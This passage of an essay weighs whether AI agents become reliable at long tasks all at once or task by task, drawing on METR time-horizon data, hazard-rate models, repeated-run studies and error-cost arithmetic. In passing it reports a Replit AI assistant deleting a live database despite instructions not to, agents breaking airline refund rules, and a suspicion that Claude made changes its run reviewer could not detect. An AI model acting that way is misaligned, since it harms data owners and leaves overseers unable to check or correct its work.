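Programmers had good checkers long before they had AI agents. A compiler rejects code that breaks the rules of the language, and a test shows whether a function returns the expected result. An agent can easily run both hundreds of times. Formal mathematics has even better checkers, because a proof-checking program accepts a proof only if every step follows from the ones before it.

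Even these checks cover only what someone has thought to specify. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations* (2026) studied models that write formal statements of what a program should do, so that software can prove that the program does it. If the statement is too weak, a proof can succeed but show very little. Research summarised in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) found that simple rule-based checkers rarely accept a wrong answer but reject many right ones, and that this problem gets worse as the models they check get stronger.

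Economic theory lies somewhere in between. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) used one AI model to attack claims that another had helped develop. The attacks produced real leads but also false alarms, which a person had to sort out. A failed attack was some evidence for the claim but not proof, since both models might have accepted the same flawed lemma.

Voting and checking are both hard to apply in design, advice and negotiation. Ten good poster designs will all be different, so software can't count them as votes for the same answer. A client may not learn for years whether pension advice was good. A negotiator can't make an opening offer eleven times and keep the best one, because the other side has already heard the first. Parts of this work are easier to check, including the sums in the pension advice and whether an offer stays within the client's budget. An agent could become reliable at those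 parts but remain unreliable at the judgement that connects them.

The threshold for voting therefore supports the common-threshold view less than it first seems to. Voting requires only that a model be right more often than not, and current models probably are on many small, routine steps. If that were the main obstacle, firms could already remove most of the remaining errors by paying for more attempts. They can't because attempts share errors, much work doesn't divide into steps with comparable answers, and often nobody has an easy way to tell whether a step is right. An extra nine of reliability from a better model would help with the first problem only if it removed the shared errors too.

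The same voting software can work across fields such as accounting and law, but checking usually requires knowledge of the field. A test suite for payroll software can't check a lease, and someone who understands leases has to decide what to check for. On this point the evidence favours the task-by-task view, and it is consistent with Douglas's later opinion that agents struggle most where nothing gives a clear signal of success.

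A single model that could check work in every field would change this and give the common-threshold view a plausible mechanism. The judges that Hossain and colleagues tested are not yet that good, since their accuracy was much lower on one kind of comparison than on another. A more modest possibility is that AI makes checkers easier to build in every field. When models wrote formal statements about programs, GPT-4 made syntax errors in 27% of its attempts and Claude Opus 4.5 in 1%. If models also become good at writing tests and audit rules, many fields could get their own checkers within a few years of each other, though each would still need people who can say what the checker should accept.

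## Do agents fail at random, or on particular tasks?

The formula *p*ⁿ and the arithmetic of voting are both based on the assumption that mistakes are random, so an agent that fails a task today may pass it tomorrow. But an agent can also fail a long task because it can't do one part of it, and then it will fail every time. Slightly better odds at each step greatly reduce random failures, but they hardly help if the agent can't do part of the task.

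### Timing tasks on people

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has the most useful data on this question. Its main test set contains about 230 tasks, mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score each one as passed or failed. To find out how long a task takes, METR pays skilled professionals to do it as fast as they can, then averages the times of those who succeed. For some tasks it has to rely on an expert's estimate. An agent then attempts each task several times, usually six according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, and METR fits a curve to the results:

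success rate = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵇ)

Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, and *h* is the agent's 50% time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. The slope *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR reads the 80% horizon off the same curve.

A two-hour horizon describes how hard the tasks are, and the agent usually finishes them several times faster than a person. The professionals start with no background knowledge of the project, so METR compares them to a new hire or a freelancer. An experienced employee would often need less time. Horizons in other kinds of work can differ from these by orders of magnitude.

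Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives a 50% horizon of about 4.9 hours for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months later with a horizon of about 12 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who now works at METR, gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for the Opus 4.6 estimate. Cotra doesn't take the estimate literally because the task set contains few very long tasks and many of their human completion times are guesses. In May 2026, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

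On 20 November 2026, METR published results from a new set of much longer tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of task that leading models can complete is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. The models still did worse than people on open-ended work that calls for judgement.

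That pace is about twice the long-run average of one doubling every seven months. If error rates per step halved every 3.6 months, then under the simple formula an agent would go from 10% to 90% success on a given task in about 16 months instead of two and a half years.

### A half-life for agents

In Forethought's *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (May 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple explanation of METR's results. His model assumes that an agent that has not yet failed has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, counted in minutes of human work. Statisticians call this chance the hazard rate. A constant hazard rate gives the agent a half-life, like a radioactive atom. If it succeeds half the time on one-hour tasks, it succeeds a quarter of the time on two-hour tasks and an eighth of the time on three-hour tasks. This is the formula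 *p*ⁿ again, with minutes in place of steps.

The model predicts that an agent's 80% horizon, the length of task it completes 80% of the time, should be about a third of its 50% horizon. The 90% horizon should be about a seventh of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. If horizons double every seven months, the 99% horizon reaches any given length about four years after the 50% horizon does. At the faster recent pace, the lag would be a little under two years.

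The early data fitted a constant failure rate fairly well. That model predicts an 80% horizon about a third as long as the 50% horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then the best model on METR's tasks, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, about a quarter as long. Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks, that failing any one of them can fail the whole task, and that agents recover poorly from earlier mistakes.

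People's results did not fit the constant-hazard model. About half of their attempts at 90-minute tasks succeeded, so the model implies a success rate of about 6% on twelve-hour tasks, but the actual rate was above 20%.

Gus Hamilton then fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which allows the hazard to change:

success rate = 0.5ˣ, where *x* = (*t*/*h*)ᵏ

The number *k* measures how quickly risk builds up as tasks get longer. If *k* is 1, a task twice as long carries twice the risk, and the curve is the same as Ord's. If *k* is below 1, the risk is concentrated near the start, so an agent that gets through the first stretch is less likely to fail in the next one. If *k* is above 1, the agent becomes more likely to fail as the task goes on. Hamilton found that *k* was below 1 for every model, typically about 0.6, and about 0.37 for people.

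The table shows what these values mean for someone, or something, that succeeds half the time on one-hour tasks.

| Value of *k* | Success on 7½-minute tasks | Success on 1-hour tasks | Success on 8-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (constant hazard) | 92% | 50% | 0.4% |
| 0.6 (typical AI model) | 82% | 50% | 9% |
| 0.37 (people) | 73% | 50% | 22% |

A low *k* therefore means a higher success rate on very long tasks but a lower one on short tasks. Humans' low *k* may partly reflect the mix of people METR hired, since stronger professionals would account for most of the successes on long tasks.

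Ord accepted the correction in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* in February 2026. He found it convincing that *k* was significantly below 1 for every model. The better fit alone did not persuade him, because a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well.

This change makes a sudden threshold less likely. With a constant hazard, an agent goes from 10% to 90% success on a given task when its horizon becomes 22 times as long. If *k* is 0.6, the horizon has to become about 170 times as long. With horizons doubling every 3.6 months, that takes 27 months instead of 16. Raising the required success rate from 99% to 99.9% also shortens the tasks an agent can do by a factor of about 46, compared with 10 under a constant hazard.

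### The unmeasured 99%

The 99% horizon, which matters most for automation, is far less certain than the 50% horizon. For an agent with a 50% horizon of two hours, the constant-hazard model gives a 99% horizon of 104 seconds, METR's curve with a slope of 1 gives 73 seconds, and a Weibull curve with a *k* of 0.6 gives six seconds. When Ord compared METR's curve and a Weibull curve, both fitted to METR's data, the Weibull estimate was one-twentieth of METR's. If horizons double every seven months, that difference amounts to two and a half years of progress. METR's curve fits slightly better and Ord slightly prefers the Weibull on theoretical grounds, but he concludes that nobody knows which is right.

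METR doesn't publish 99% horizons. It says that it would need many more very short tasks, and that a few broken ones could distort the result. To show with 95% confidence that an agent fails less than 1% of the time, METR would need about 300 successes in a row on separate tasks of similar length, which is more tasks than its set contained.

Even the 80% horizon depends heavily on a few surprising failures. Models sometimes fail tasks that should be very easy for them, and METR's curve has to flatten to fit these failures because it otherwise gives them almost no probability. In March, METR (2026) tested this by recalculating Opus 4.6's horizons as if it had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. The curve became steeper, which almost doubled the 80% horizon, to more than two hours, but lowered the 50% horizon from 12 hours to nine. Much of the apparent fall in hazard for this model may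 therefore come from a few failures on short tasks.

The growth rate of AI time horizons is much better known than their length. When METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks in January, the long-run doubling time stayed at 196 days. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for errors in the recorded times for people to complete the tasks and for people's failed attempts. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a plausible systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

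Hamilton's fits also suggest that progress has lengthened horizons at every success rate by about the same factor, since *k* has changed little between models. If that continues, the 99% horizon will grow as fast as the 50% horizon. But an employer would still not know whether to expect dependable work on tasks of six seconds or two minutes.

### Are long tasks just harder?

METR's curves use only whether a run passed, not when it failed, so these data can't directly show that an agent becomes less likely to fail as it works. The falling hazard comes from comparing short tasks with long ones, and a mix of easy and hard tasks can also produce it.

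Suppose an agent has a half-life of 30 minutes on half of all tasks and eight hours on the other half, and that the hazard stays constant during each run. It would succeed on 36% of four-hour tasks and 25% of eight-hour tasks. If all tasks had the same half-life, doubling the length would square the success rate, reducing it from 36% to 13%. The agent does better than that because nearly all its successes come from the easier half. A Weibull curve fitted to these results would show a falling hazard, even though the hazard is constant within each run.

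Jacob Hilton goes further in *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* and drops accumulation altogether. A longer task has more parts, so it is more likely to include an unusually hard one, and Hilton assumes that success depends only on the hardest part. He assigns random numbers to the task and to the AI model, with more numbers for longer tasks and stronger models. The model succeeds if its highest number is above the task's highest. Since each number is equally likely to be the highest, the model's chance of success is its share of all the numbers. If it has as many numbers as the task, it succeeds half the time. On a task ten times as long, it succeeds one time in eleven, or 9%, whereas a constant hazard would give 0.1%.

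This is METR's curve with a slope of exactly 1. Hilton found that METR's method gave slopes from 0.71 to 1.13 for 14 language models, and 0.56 for people. Errors in the human times would flatten the curves, so if the theory is right, the slopes should be slightly below 1. METR later found that a curve with the same slope for every model predicted results on tasks left out of the fitting better than the other curves it tried. That is also consistent with Hilton's account, though it doesn't rule out the others.

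Hilton thinks the hardest part of a task isn't all that matters, because agents also make mistakes on easy parts, and says a better model would combine both causes of failure. Ord replied that a more natural model would have the agent face a series of challenges of varying difficulty. He described the constant hazard rate as a first approximation that he expected others to improve on.

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, gives another reason to doubt that each minute of human work adds an equal chance of failure. The study fitted a more flexible curve to 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Tasks that take humans 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two, whereas a constant hazard would give them 15 times the risk. Outside that range, difficulty rose steadily with task length, so extending an AI's time horizon from three minutes to 30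 takes much less progress than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours.

### A study that found the opposite

In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, Mittal (2026) reports that the hazard rises during a run. The study is about agents that make decisions in businesses, but its tasks are synthetic. Nine models were tested on four tasks: keeping account balances, following a variable through a series of assignments, applying edits to a short string, and following a hidden chain by inspecting one link at a time. Every step depended on earlier ones, and a program computed the right answer. However, across 10,664 runs, a constant success rate per step fit 28 of the 36 combinations of model and task better than the alternatives Mittal tried.

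Accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of long runs to 44% in the last third, which is the main evidence for a rising hazard. A constant hazard would also make accuracy fall, because these averages include steps taken after an agent had already gone wrong, and Mittal reports that agents rarely recovered. If no run recovered, a constant hazard that caused the same relative drop would give about 93% accuracy in the first third. The actual figure of 58% suggests that many runs failed almost at once and that the rest lasted fairly well.

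Mittal's projections suggest the same mixture. The study gives an average reliability of 61% per step and projects 42% success on eight-step tasks. If every step independently had a 61% chance of success, only about 2% of eight-step tasks would succeed (0.61⁸). The 42% figure would make sense if some combinations of model and task almost always succeed and others almost always fail.

The hidden-chain task gives better evidence that the hazard can rise. Seven of the nine models always succeeded when the chain had two links, yet none succeeded more than a third of the time with 16. Qwen2.5-72B succeeded 87% of the time with eight links. If the hazard were constant, it would have succeeded about 76% of the time with 16, but it succeeded only 13% of the time. This drop suggests that the model can follow a chain only up to a certain length, and difficulty clearly builds up with length in this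 task.

These results are compatible with Hamilton's. In Mittal's tasks the agent repeats the same kind of operation, so longer tasks differ from shorter ones only in their number of steps. METR's tasks differ in nearly every other way too, and differences in difficulty between projects can hide changes within a run. METR's tasks also involve a lot of programming, where error messages help an agent fix its mistakes. Mittal tested mostly small or old models, such as GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku. Sinha and colleagues found that earlier mistakes no longer lowered accuracy once models wrote out their reasoning, so newer models might show no rise in errors.

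### Running the same task again

Running the same agent on the same task several times is a much better test of whether agents fail by chance than fitting curves to average success rates, which can't settle the question. METR describes such results for GPT-5, which had a 50% horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, the agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

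If every run were a fair coin toss, six runs would all succeed on about 1/64 of tasks and all fail on another 1/64, so they would agree on only about 3%. METR found that they agreed on about two-thirds. Differences in task length within the group don't explain this. Under Ord's original model, the success rate would range from 63% on the shortest of these tasks to 40% on the longest, and six runs would still agree on no more than about 7% of them.

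Some of the human times must be wrong, so a group of supposedly similar tasks could be more varied than it looks. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts by its professionals fall within a factor of three of a task's true length. But even if the tasks really ranged from 40 minutes to six hours, a constant hazard would produce agreement on only about 30–35% of the shortest and longest tasks, and on fewer in between. Errors of that size are therefore too small to produce the split.

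A simplified version of METR's result shows how much an agent's success depends on the task. Suppose the agent's chance of success is 100% on a third of the tasks, zero on another third and 50% on the rest. On a task picked at random, the first run succeeds half the time. A second run on the same task succeeds 83% of the time if the first succeeded, but only 17% of the time if it failed. Two-thirds of all failures occur on tasks that the agent never solves, and a third on tasks where another attempt might have worked.

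On tasks near its horizon, GPT-5 therefore seems to have failed more often because it lacked the capability than because it was unreliable. This also limits how much repeated attempts can help. With a perfect checker and unlimited attempts, the agent in the simplified example would solve two-thirds of the tasks instead of half. An improvement that only made its runs more consistent would not help it solve the remaining third.

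However, six runs can't establish that an agent always or never solves a task. An agent with a 10% chance of success fails six times in a row 53% of the time, so GPT-5 could probably have solved some of the "never" tasks with more attempts. Likewise, an agent with a 90% chance of success passes all six runs 53% of the time, so it could look perfectly reliable in this test and still fail one time in ten, which is too often for many jobs.

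The split also comes from one model on one range of tasks. Near the horizon, success rates are close to 50% by definition, and that average can include many easy tasks and many impossible ones. Where an agent succeeds 98% of the time, its few failures could mostly be accidents, or they could come from a few tasks that it always gets wrong. Employers would hand over tasks with such high success rates first, and METR has not published a similar split for them.

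If an agent always fails at the same invoices, a firm can identify them by testing and send them to a person, but if it fails on a random 2% of invoices, somebody has to check every one. Failures tied to particular tasks are therefore easier to manage, provided the firm can recognise those tasks in advance. METR's runs repeat exactly the same task, whereas next month's invoices will differ from this month's in ways that may affect whether the agent succeeds.

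This evidence weakens the claim that agents fail at long tasks mainly because small errors add up. Errors do add up in tasks made of many similar steps, such as Sinha and colleagues' running sums and Mittal's chains, but this explains only part of the failures in METR's more varied software projects. A better model would then improve by completing tasks that earlier models could not do, as well as by making fewer small errors.

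That progress can still be abrupt. METR compared Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 on the six public tasks that the older model didn't always solve. Opus 4.6 solved three of them every time, including one that Opus 4.5 had never solved. It solved two others more than 80% of the time and still never solved the last. Four of the six are research problems in which the agent must optimise something, such as a program's speed, and METR says Opus 4.6 is particularly good at such work. Anthropic told METR it had not trained on any of the public tasks. Without the public tasks, Opus 4.6's horizon falls from 12 hours to about seven, so a handful of related problems accounted for much of its apparent lead.

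## Is reliability one ability that improves everywhere together?

Suppose an AI agent in an accounts office files an invoice under the wrong supplier. It may have lost track of which invoice it was handling, skipped a check, or taken a different approach from the one that worked yesterday. Agents can fail in these ways in any field, so a better model might reduce such mistakes everywhere. But the agent may also have misread the firm's old accounting program, or not been aware that the office files refunds separately or that two suppliers merged last year. Someone would have to tell the agent about the merger even if it ran on a much better model.

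The common-threshold view is right only if most failures have causes that are shared across fields. A single failure can have both a local and a shared cause. For example, an agent may not know a local rule and also fail to ask about it, and knowing when to ask is useful in every job.

### The parts of reliability

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, by a Princeton group that includes Narayanan, examines whether agents have become more reliable as they have become more capable. It takes four dimensions of reliability from industries such as aviation and nuclear power and defines twelve metrics for them.

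| Dimension | What the metrics cover | Change in newer models |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency (4 metrics) | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, use the same kinds of action, take them in the same order and cost about the same | Little |
| Robustness (3) | Whether the agent does as well when tools fail, data formats change or someone rewords the instructions | Near the maximum for faults and formats, modest gains for rewording |
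| Predictability (3) | Whether stated confidence matches the success rate, whether it is higher on tasks the agent gets right, and a score that combines both | Confidence matches success better, but agents are not consistently better at spotting their own failures |
| Safety (2) | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how serious the breaches are | Far fewer breaches |

The researchers used two benchmarks, τ-bench and GAIA, to test 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. In τ-bench, the agent handles customer service for an airline, talking to a simulated customer and changing bookings. The researchers kept only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because an earlier check had found errors in the other 24. GAIA tests a general assistant, which has to browse the web, handle files and reason in several steps. They used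 only the 165 questions in GAIA's validation set.

Each model attempted every task five times. GPT-4o also wrote five rewordings of each task, and the researchers changed date formats and data field names and disrupted tool calls with a probability of 20%. After each task, they asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. GPT-4o then read the record of the run and judged whether the agent had broken any rules.

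Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose steadily on both benchmarks, while overall reliability rose only slightly. (The overall score averages consistency, robustness and predictability, but leaves out safety because an average could hide a rare disaster.) Reliability improved moderately on the customer-service tasks and barely on GAIA. The researchers suggest that customer service is easier to do reliably because the agent has few possible actions, so a reworded request usually leads to the same ones. On the open web, a slightly different reading of a question can start a quite different search and lead to further errors. They add that other differences between the benchmarks may also have contributed.

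These results count against the idea that reliability is one ability, since its parts improved at different speeds and the same models improved more in one setting than in the other. But the three companies' leading models had similar overall scores, which suggests that some of the same obstacles limit them all.

The uneven progress in predictability matters a lot for automation because a firm that wants to check only the doubtful cases needs an agent that is more confident when it succeeds than when it fails. An agent that reports 70% confidence on every task and succeeds on 70% of them estimates its average performance perfectly, but its confidence doesn't help the firm find the failures. On the customer-service tasks, most models' confidence distinguished successes from failures no better than chance, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 showed modest ability. On GAIA, most models could distinguish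 them to some extent, but newer models were no better overall.

The near-perfect scores for handling faults may be too high. The researchers' software retried each disrupted call before reporting a failure to the agent. The first retry worked 30% of the time and later ones more often, so agents saw failures on far fewer than 20% of calls.

The lack of progress in consistency is also hard to interpret, because the measure gives a perfect score to an agent that fails every time. If an agent succeeds on a share *p* of its runs at a task, it scores (2*p* − 1)² for that task, and the researchers average this over all tasks. An agent that always solves 60% of tasks and never solves the others scores 1, while one that solves every task 60% of the time scores 0.04. When a better model solves a task in two runs out of five that it previously always failed, its score for that task falls from 1 to 0.04,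 although it has become more useful. This may partly explain why small models were often as consistent as large ones, though the researchers suggest that large models vary more because they know more ways to approach a task. The average could stay flat even if models became dependable at older tasks, because they might also start to solve harder ones some of the time.

Two benchmarks are also too few to show how reliability varies between occupations. The researchers ran each benchmark with only one scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools, and they acknowledge that other scaffolds could give quite different results.

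### Does enough capability bring reliability with it?

Reliability is worth measuring separately from accuracy because two imperfect models with the same accuracy can differ in whether a firm can tell in advance which tasks they will fail. One objection is that a sufficiently capable model will also be reliable, since an agent that is always right is also perfectly consistent and can truthfully say it is certain every time. In an appendix, the Princeton researchers agree that this is true of a perfect agent but say it has little practical importance. Current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks, and the researchers expect this to continue as the field designs harder benchmarks.

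This reply works better for benchmarks than for jobs. Researchers replace a benchmark once models have mastered it, but running a payroll doesn't become harder because models improve. High accuracy also leaves little room for inconsistency. By the researchers' formula, an agent with 70% accuracy can have a consistency as low as 0.16, but the minimum rises to 0.64 at 90% accuracy and 0.96 at 99%.

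Robustness doesn't follow from accuracy as consistency does. An agent can get 99% of a test right and still do badly when a customer words a request differently or a supplier redesigns a form. So greater capability should eventually make agents consistent at a field's familiar tasks, but it doesn't guarantee that they will cope with unfamiliar versions.

### Why the same agent succeeds one day and fails the next

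In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) had agents repeat the same tasks on OSWorld, a test of everyday desktop computer work, to find out why results vary between runs. An agent built on GPT-5 solved about 78% of the tasks at least once in ten runs but only about 36% in all ten, so it had mixed results on about 42%. GPT-5 had mixed results on about a third of METR's software tasks near its time horizon, so inconsistency seems to have been at least as large a problem in computer use as in software.

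The researchers tried several changes and counted how many tasks each agent solved in three runs out of three.

| Condition | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original instructions | 45% | 61% | 36% |
| Cosmetic changes to the environment between runs | 42% | 56% | 36% |
| Clearer instructions | 58% | 67% | 38% |
| Up to five retries, told only that the attempt had failed | 56% | 67% | 50% |
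| Up to five retries, told what was missing | 63% | 71% | 63% |

The clearer instructions specified what the grading program would check without giving away how to do the task. An unclear instruction might tell the agent to save a report but leave out the format. An agent that picks a different reasonable format each time will pass some runs and fail others, and its failures will look random even though they result from the missing requirement. A new employee with the same instructions might make the same mistake.

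Such missing standards are a local cause of failure, but they explain only part of the inconsistency. Clearer instructions removed about a fifth of the shortfall from perfect reliability for GPT-5, about a sixth for Claude and hardly any for Kimi. The retries show what an agent could do if a person or system always recognised its failures and told it what was wrong, which few workplaces can provide.

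Removing randomness did not reliably help either. When the randomness in word choice was turned off, the share of tasks solved in all three runs rose from 13% to 18% for one small model and from 15% to 21% for another, but fell from 22% to 17% for a third. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues also gave agents plans based on what had worked and failed in earlier runs. After two rounds, GPT-5 rose from 58% to 65% and Kimi from 38% to 42%, while Claude slipped from 67% to 66%. They suspect that Claude, which prefers to solve tasks with code, made changes that the software reviewing its runs could not detect. All agents may share the problem of varying between runs, but these attempts to fix it worked differently from model to model.

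### Similar growth from different starting points

If progress is general, agents should improve at similar speeds in different fields. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, published in July 2025, compares the speed of improvement on nine benchmarks. METR ran few new tests and worked out each model's 50% time horizon from published scores and estimates of how long the tasks take people.

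In software, competition mathematics and science questions, the best models had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes, which doubled every two to six months. For operating a computer through its screen or a web browser, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at similar rates. The horizon of Tesla's driver-assistance system doubled only about every 20 months. METR found no field in which growth was clearly slower than exponential.

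Similar growth rates are good evidence that progress in different fields has some shared causes. But if fields start from different levels, they reach any given standard at different times. Suppose work in two fields becomes worth handing over once the horizon reaches 100 minutes. An agent with a 100-minute horizon in software and a two-minute horizon in computer use is ready for the software work, but needs between five and six more doublings for the computer work. That would take nearly two years at four months per doubling, and more than nine years at Tesla's pace.

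Faster general progress brings these dates closer together. If horizons in both fields doubled every two months, computer use would reach the standard less than a year after software. The common-threshold view can therefore hold when fields start at different levels, but only if general progress is fast enough to make those differences unimportant.

METR warned that its estimates were rough. It had only overall scores for the computer-use tests, so it assumed that success fell with task length as it does in software. All the data except those on driving came from benchmarks, which are easy to score and therefore to train on. The benchmarks covered almost none of the main skills in management or nursing, two of the most common highly paid occupations in the United States. METR had so few fields with short horizons that it could not tell whether such fields would catch up or stall. It noted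 that the date of broad automation will depend on the skills that AI learns last.

Computer use has since improved greatly. People solved about 72% of the original OSWorld tasks. By August 2026, according to Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), Claude Fable 5 solved 86.0% and the best agent system 90.2%. In 2025, METR quoted OSWorld's creators as saying that 75% of the failures they examined came from inaccurate mouse clicks. Clicking now seems to be a smaller part of the problem. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026), Qian examined 150 runs that five other benchmarks had marked as failures. Poor planning and failure to check results caused more of the genuine failures than clicking and similar errors did. The benchmarks were also wrong about 15.3% of the runs, mostly because the grading program had rejected a valid answer.

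Progress in accurate clicking helps in many occupations, because accountants, travel agents and insurance clerks all use screens. Much of the work on it was specific to screens, and *OSWorld 2.0* cites more than 20 projects on graphical interfaces alone. Whether occupations share a cause of failure depends on which jobs need the skill, even when developers have to work on that skill separately.

The average task in OSWorld 2.0 takes agents more than 250 steps, compared with fewer than 30 in the original, and most tasks require information from at least two applications or services. The tracking site Steel.dev lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 77.9% with credit for partly finished tasks and 41.7% when the whole task must be right. Anthropic changed some of the tasks and the grading for this run, so neither figure is comparable with official results. OpenAI reports 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra, at about 40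 minutes per task, and 65.7% for its earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, at about 75 minutes. These scores also give credit for partly finished tasks, so an employer would still have to find and complete the missing parts.

Models with similar scores can also need different improvements. *OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026) divided more than 300 computer tasks into over 2,800 subgoals to see where agents went wrong. Claude Opus 5 scored 75.7% on this test, compared with 83.4% on OSWorld. Some models were weak at clicking, while others took actions unrelated to the current subgoal. More accurate clicking would do little to fix the second problem.

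### How fields differ as tasks get longer

A model that is reliable on short tasks in several fields may not stay equally reliable on long ones. In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) tested ten open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, on 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing. The tasks would take a person from under five minutes to over two hours. Each model attempted each task three times with each of two scaffolds. The researchers gave partial credit for incomplete tasks.

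The average score with the standard scaffold fell from 0.90 on the shortest tasks to 0.44 on the longest in software, and from 0.80 to 0.63 in web research, but only from 0.74 to 0.71 in document processing. This is partly because the time a task takes a person is a poor guide to how much an agent has to do. A document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only four to eight tool calls, while a software task of the same length needs 15 to 25. An agent that gets 98% of calls right would complete six calls without error 89% of the time, but 20 calls only 67% of the time. An agent with the same reliability per step in document processing and software would therefore seem less reliable in software.

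The number of steps can't explain everything, because then every model would do worst in software. On tasks of more than half an hour, Llama 3.3 70B completed 12% of its attempts in software and 68% in web research. Mistral's 24-billion-parameter model showed the opposite pattern, completing 70% in software and 46% in web research. The two models seem to have different strengths, and neither model's reliability in one field carries over to the other.

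The best models performed more evenly across fields. DeepSeek V3, Kimi K2.5 and MiniMax M2.5 each completed at least about 75% of their attempts at these longer tasks in every field. Khanal and colleagues' figures imply a correlation of about 0.7 to 0.9 between success in one field and success in another across the ten models, where 1 would mean that results in one field exactly predicted results in the other. That suggests a large shared component, although part of the correlation comes from the smallest models, which failed at most long tasks in all fields. The researchers did not test any proprietary models, so the leading ones could be more even still. The figures are average success rates, so they measure capability as well as reliability.

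Khanal and colleagues tried a general remedy for losing track, a notepad where the agent could record important facts and see them at every step. On the longer tasks, it made six of the ten models worse and improved none. Writing and rereading notes used steps and space that the models needed for the work. A different kind of memory might do better, but this one did not raise reliability across the three fields.

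*OS-Marathon* (Wu, Ai and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on long, repetitive office work, such as entering a pile of receipts into an expense report or marking a class's exams. On one of the paper's two measures, the best agent, which used GPT-5.4, scored 83 on business tasks and 54 on insurance claims, while people scored 93 and 87. An early mistake often spoiled later work, because a receipt entered in the wrong field could displace the next entry and make the final total wrong. Giving each receipt to a separate agent didn't help, because each agent still had to work with the errors left by earlier ones.

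The agents did better when a person showed them how to handle a few of the items, because they could then apply the same procedure to the rest. If one demonstration is usually enough, each office may still have to teach its own agents, but thousands of offices could teach theirs at the same time. On the task-by-task view, automation would be slow only where teaching takes much longer, for example because unusual cases come up only a few times a year.

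## How reliable must an AI be before work is handed over?

Even if a better model cut errors at the same rate in every field, fields that need different levels of reliability would become ready to automate at different times. How reliable the AI must be for a task depends on how much it saves and how much its mistakes cost.

Say a person does the task at a cost of *w* and gets it wrong with probability *h*, and each failure costs the employer *L* on average. The employer then pays *w* + *hL* per task. An AI that works without review, at a cost of *c* and with an error rate of *e*, comes to *c* + *eL*. The AI is cheaper as long as *c* + *eL* is less than *w* + *hL*. Solving for *e* gives the tolerated error rate:

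tolerated error rate = *h* + (*w* − *c*) / *L*

This is the human error rate plus the saving per task divided by the loss per failure. If a person costs $50 per task and the AI costs $1, the saving is $49. With a human error rate of 1%, the formula gives these results:

| Loss per failure | Tolerated error rate |
|---|---|
| $500 | 10.8% |
| $5,000 | 2.0% |
| $50,000 | 1.1% |
| $5 million | 1.001% |

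When failures are cheap, the AI can make ten times as many mistakes as the person it replaces and still be worth using. When they are expensive, the saving from using the AI hardly matters, and it must make about as few mistakes as the person. The required reliability doesn't rise beyond that, even when each failure costs $5 million. This slightly supports the common-threshold view, because high-stakes occupations would have similar requirements if people made mistakes in them about equally often.

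The tolerated error rate depends only on the ratio of saving to loss, so a project that saves $4,900 and risks $50,000 also tolerates an error rate of 10.8%. The loss is harder to estimate than the saving because it averages failures of very different sizes. In the airline customer-service test in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, agents most often broke the rule against charging or refunding the wrong amount. The same paper mentions an AI assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions not to. If 99 failures in 100 cost $50 and the last costs $100,000, the average loss is about $1,050 and the tolerated error rate is 5.7%. An employer who had seen only the $50 failures would estimate the tolerated error rate at 99%.

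The formula also uses the same cost for an AI's failure as for a person's. An AI's failure may cost more, because one model can repeat the same mistake across thousands of tasks before anyone notices. If a person's failure costs $50,000 and the AI's costs $500,000, the tolerated error rate drops from 1.1% to 0.11%, and the AI can fail only about one-ninth as often as the person.

Employers also count only the losses they have to pay for, so a firm that can leave its customers with the damage will tolerate more errors than its customers would. Regulators can change this. Under Utah's agreement with Nolla Health, whose AI prescribes acne treatments, the company may not disclaim liability for harm in its terms of service (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026).

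### When is review worth paying for?

So far the employer has had to choose between a person and an unreviewed AI. Now suppose a reviewer can check the AI's work for $10 a task and catches nine in ten errors, and a person redoes whatever the reviewer rejects.

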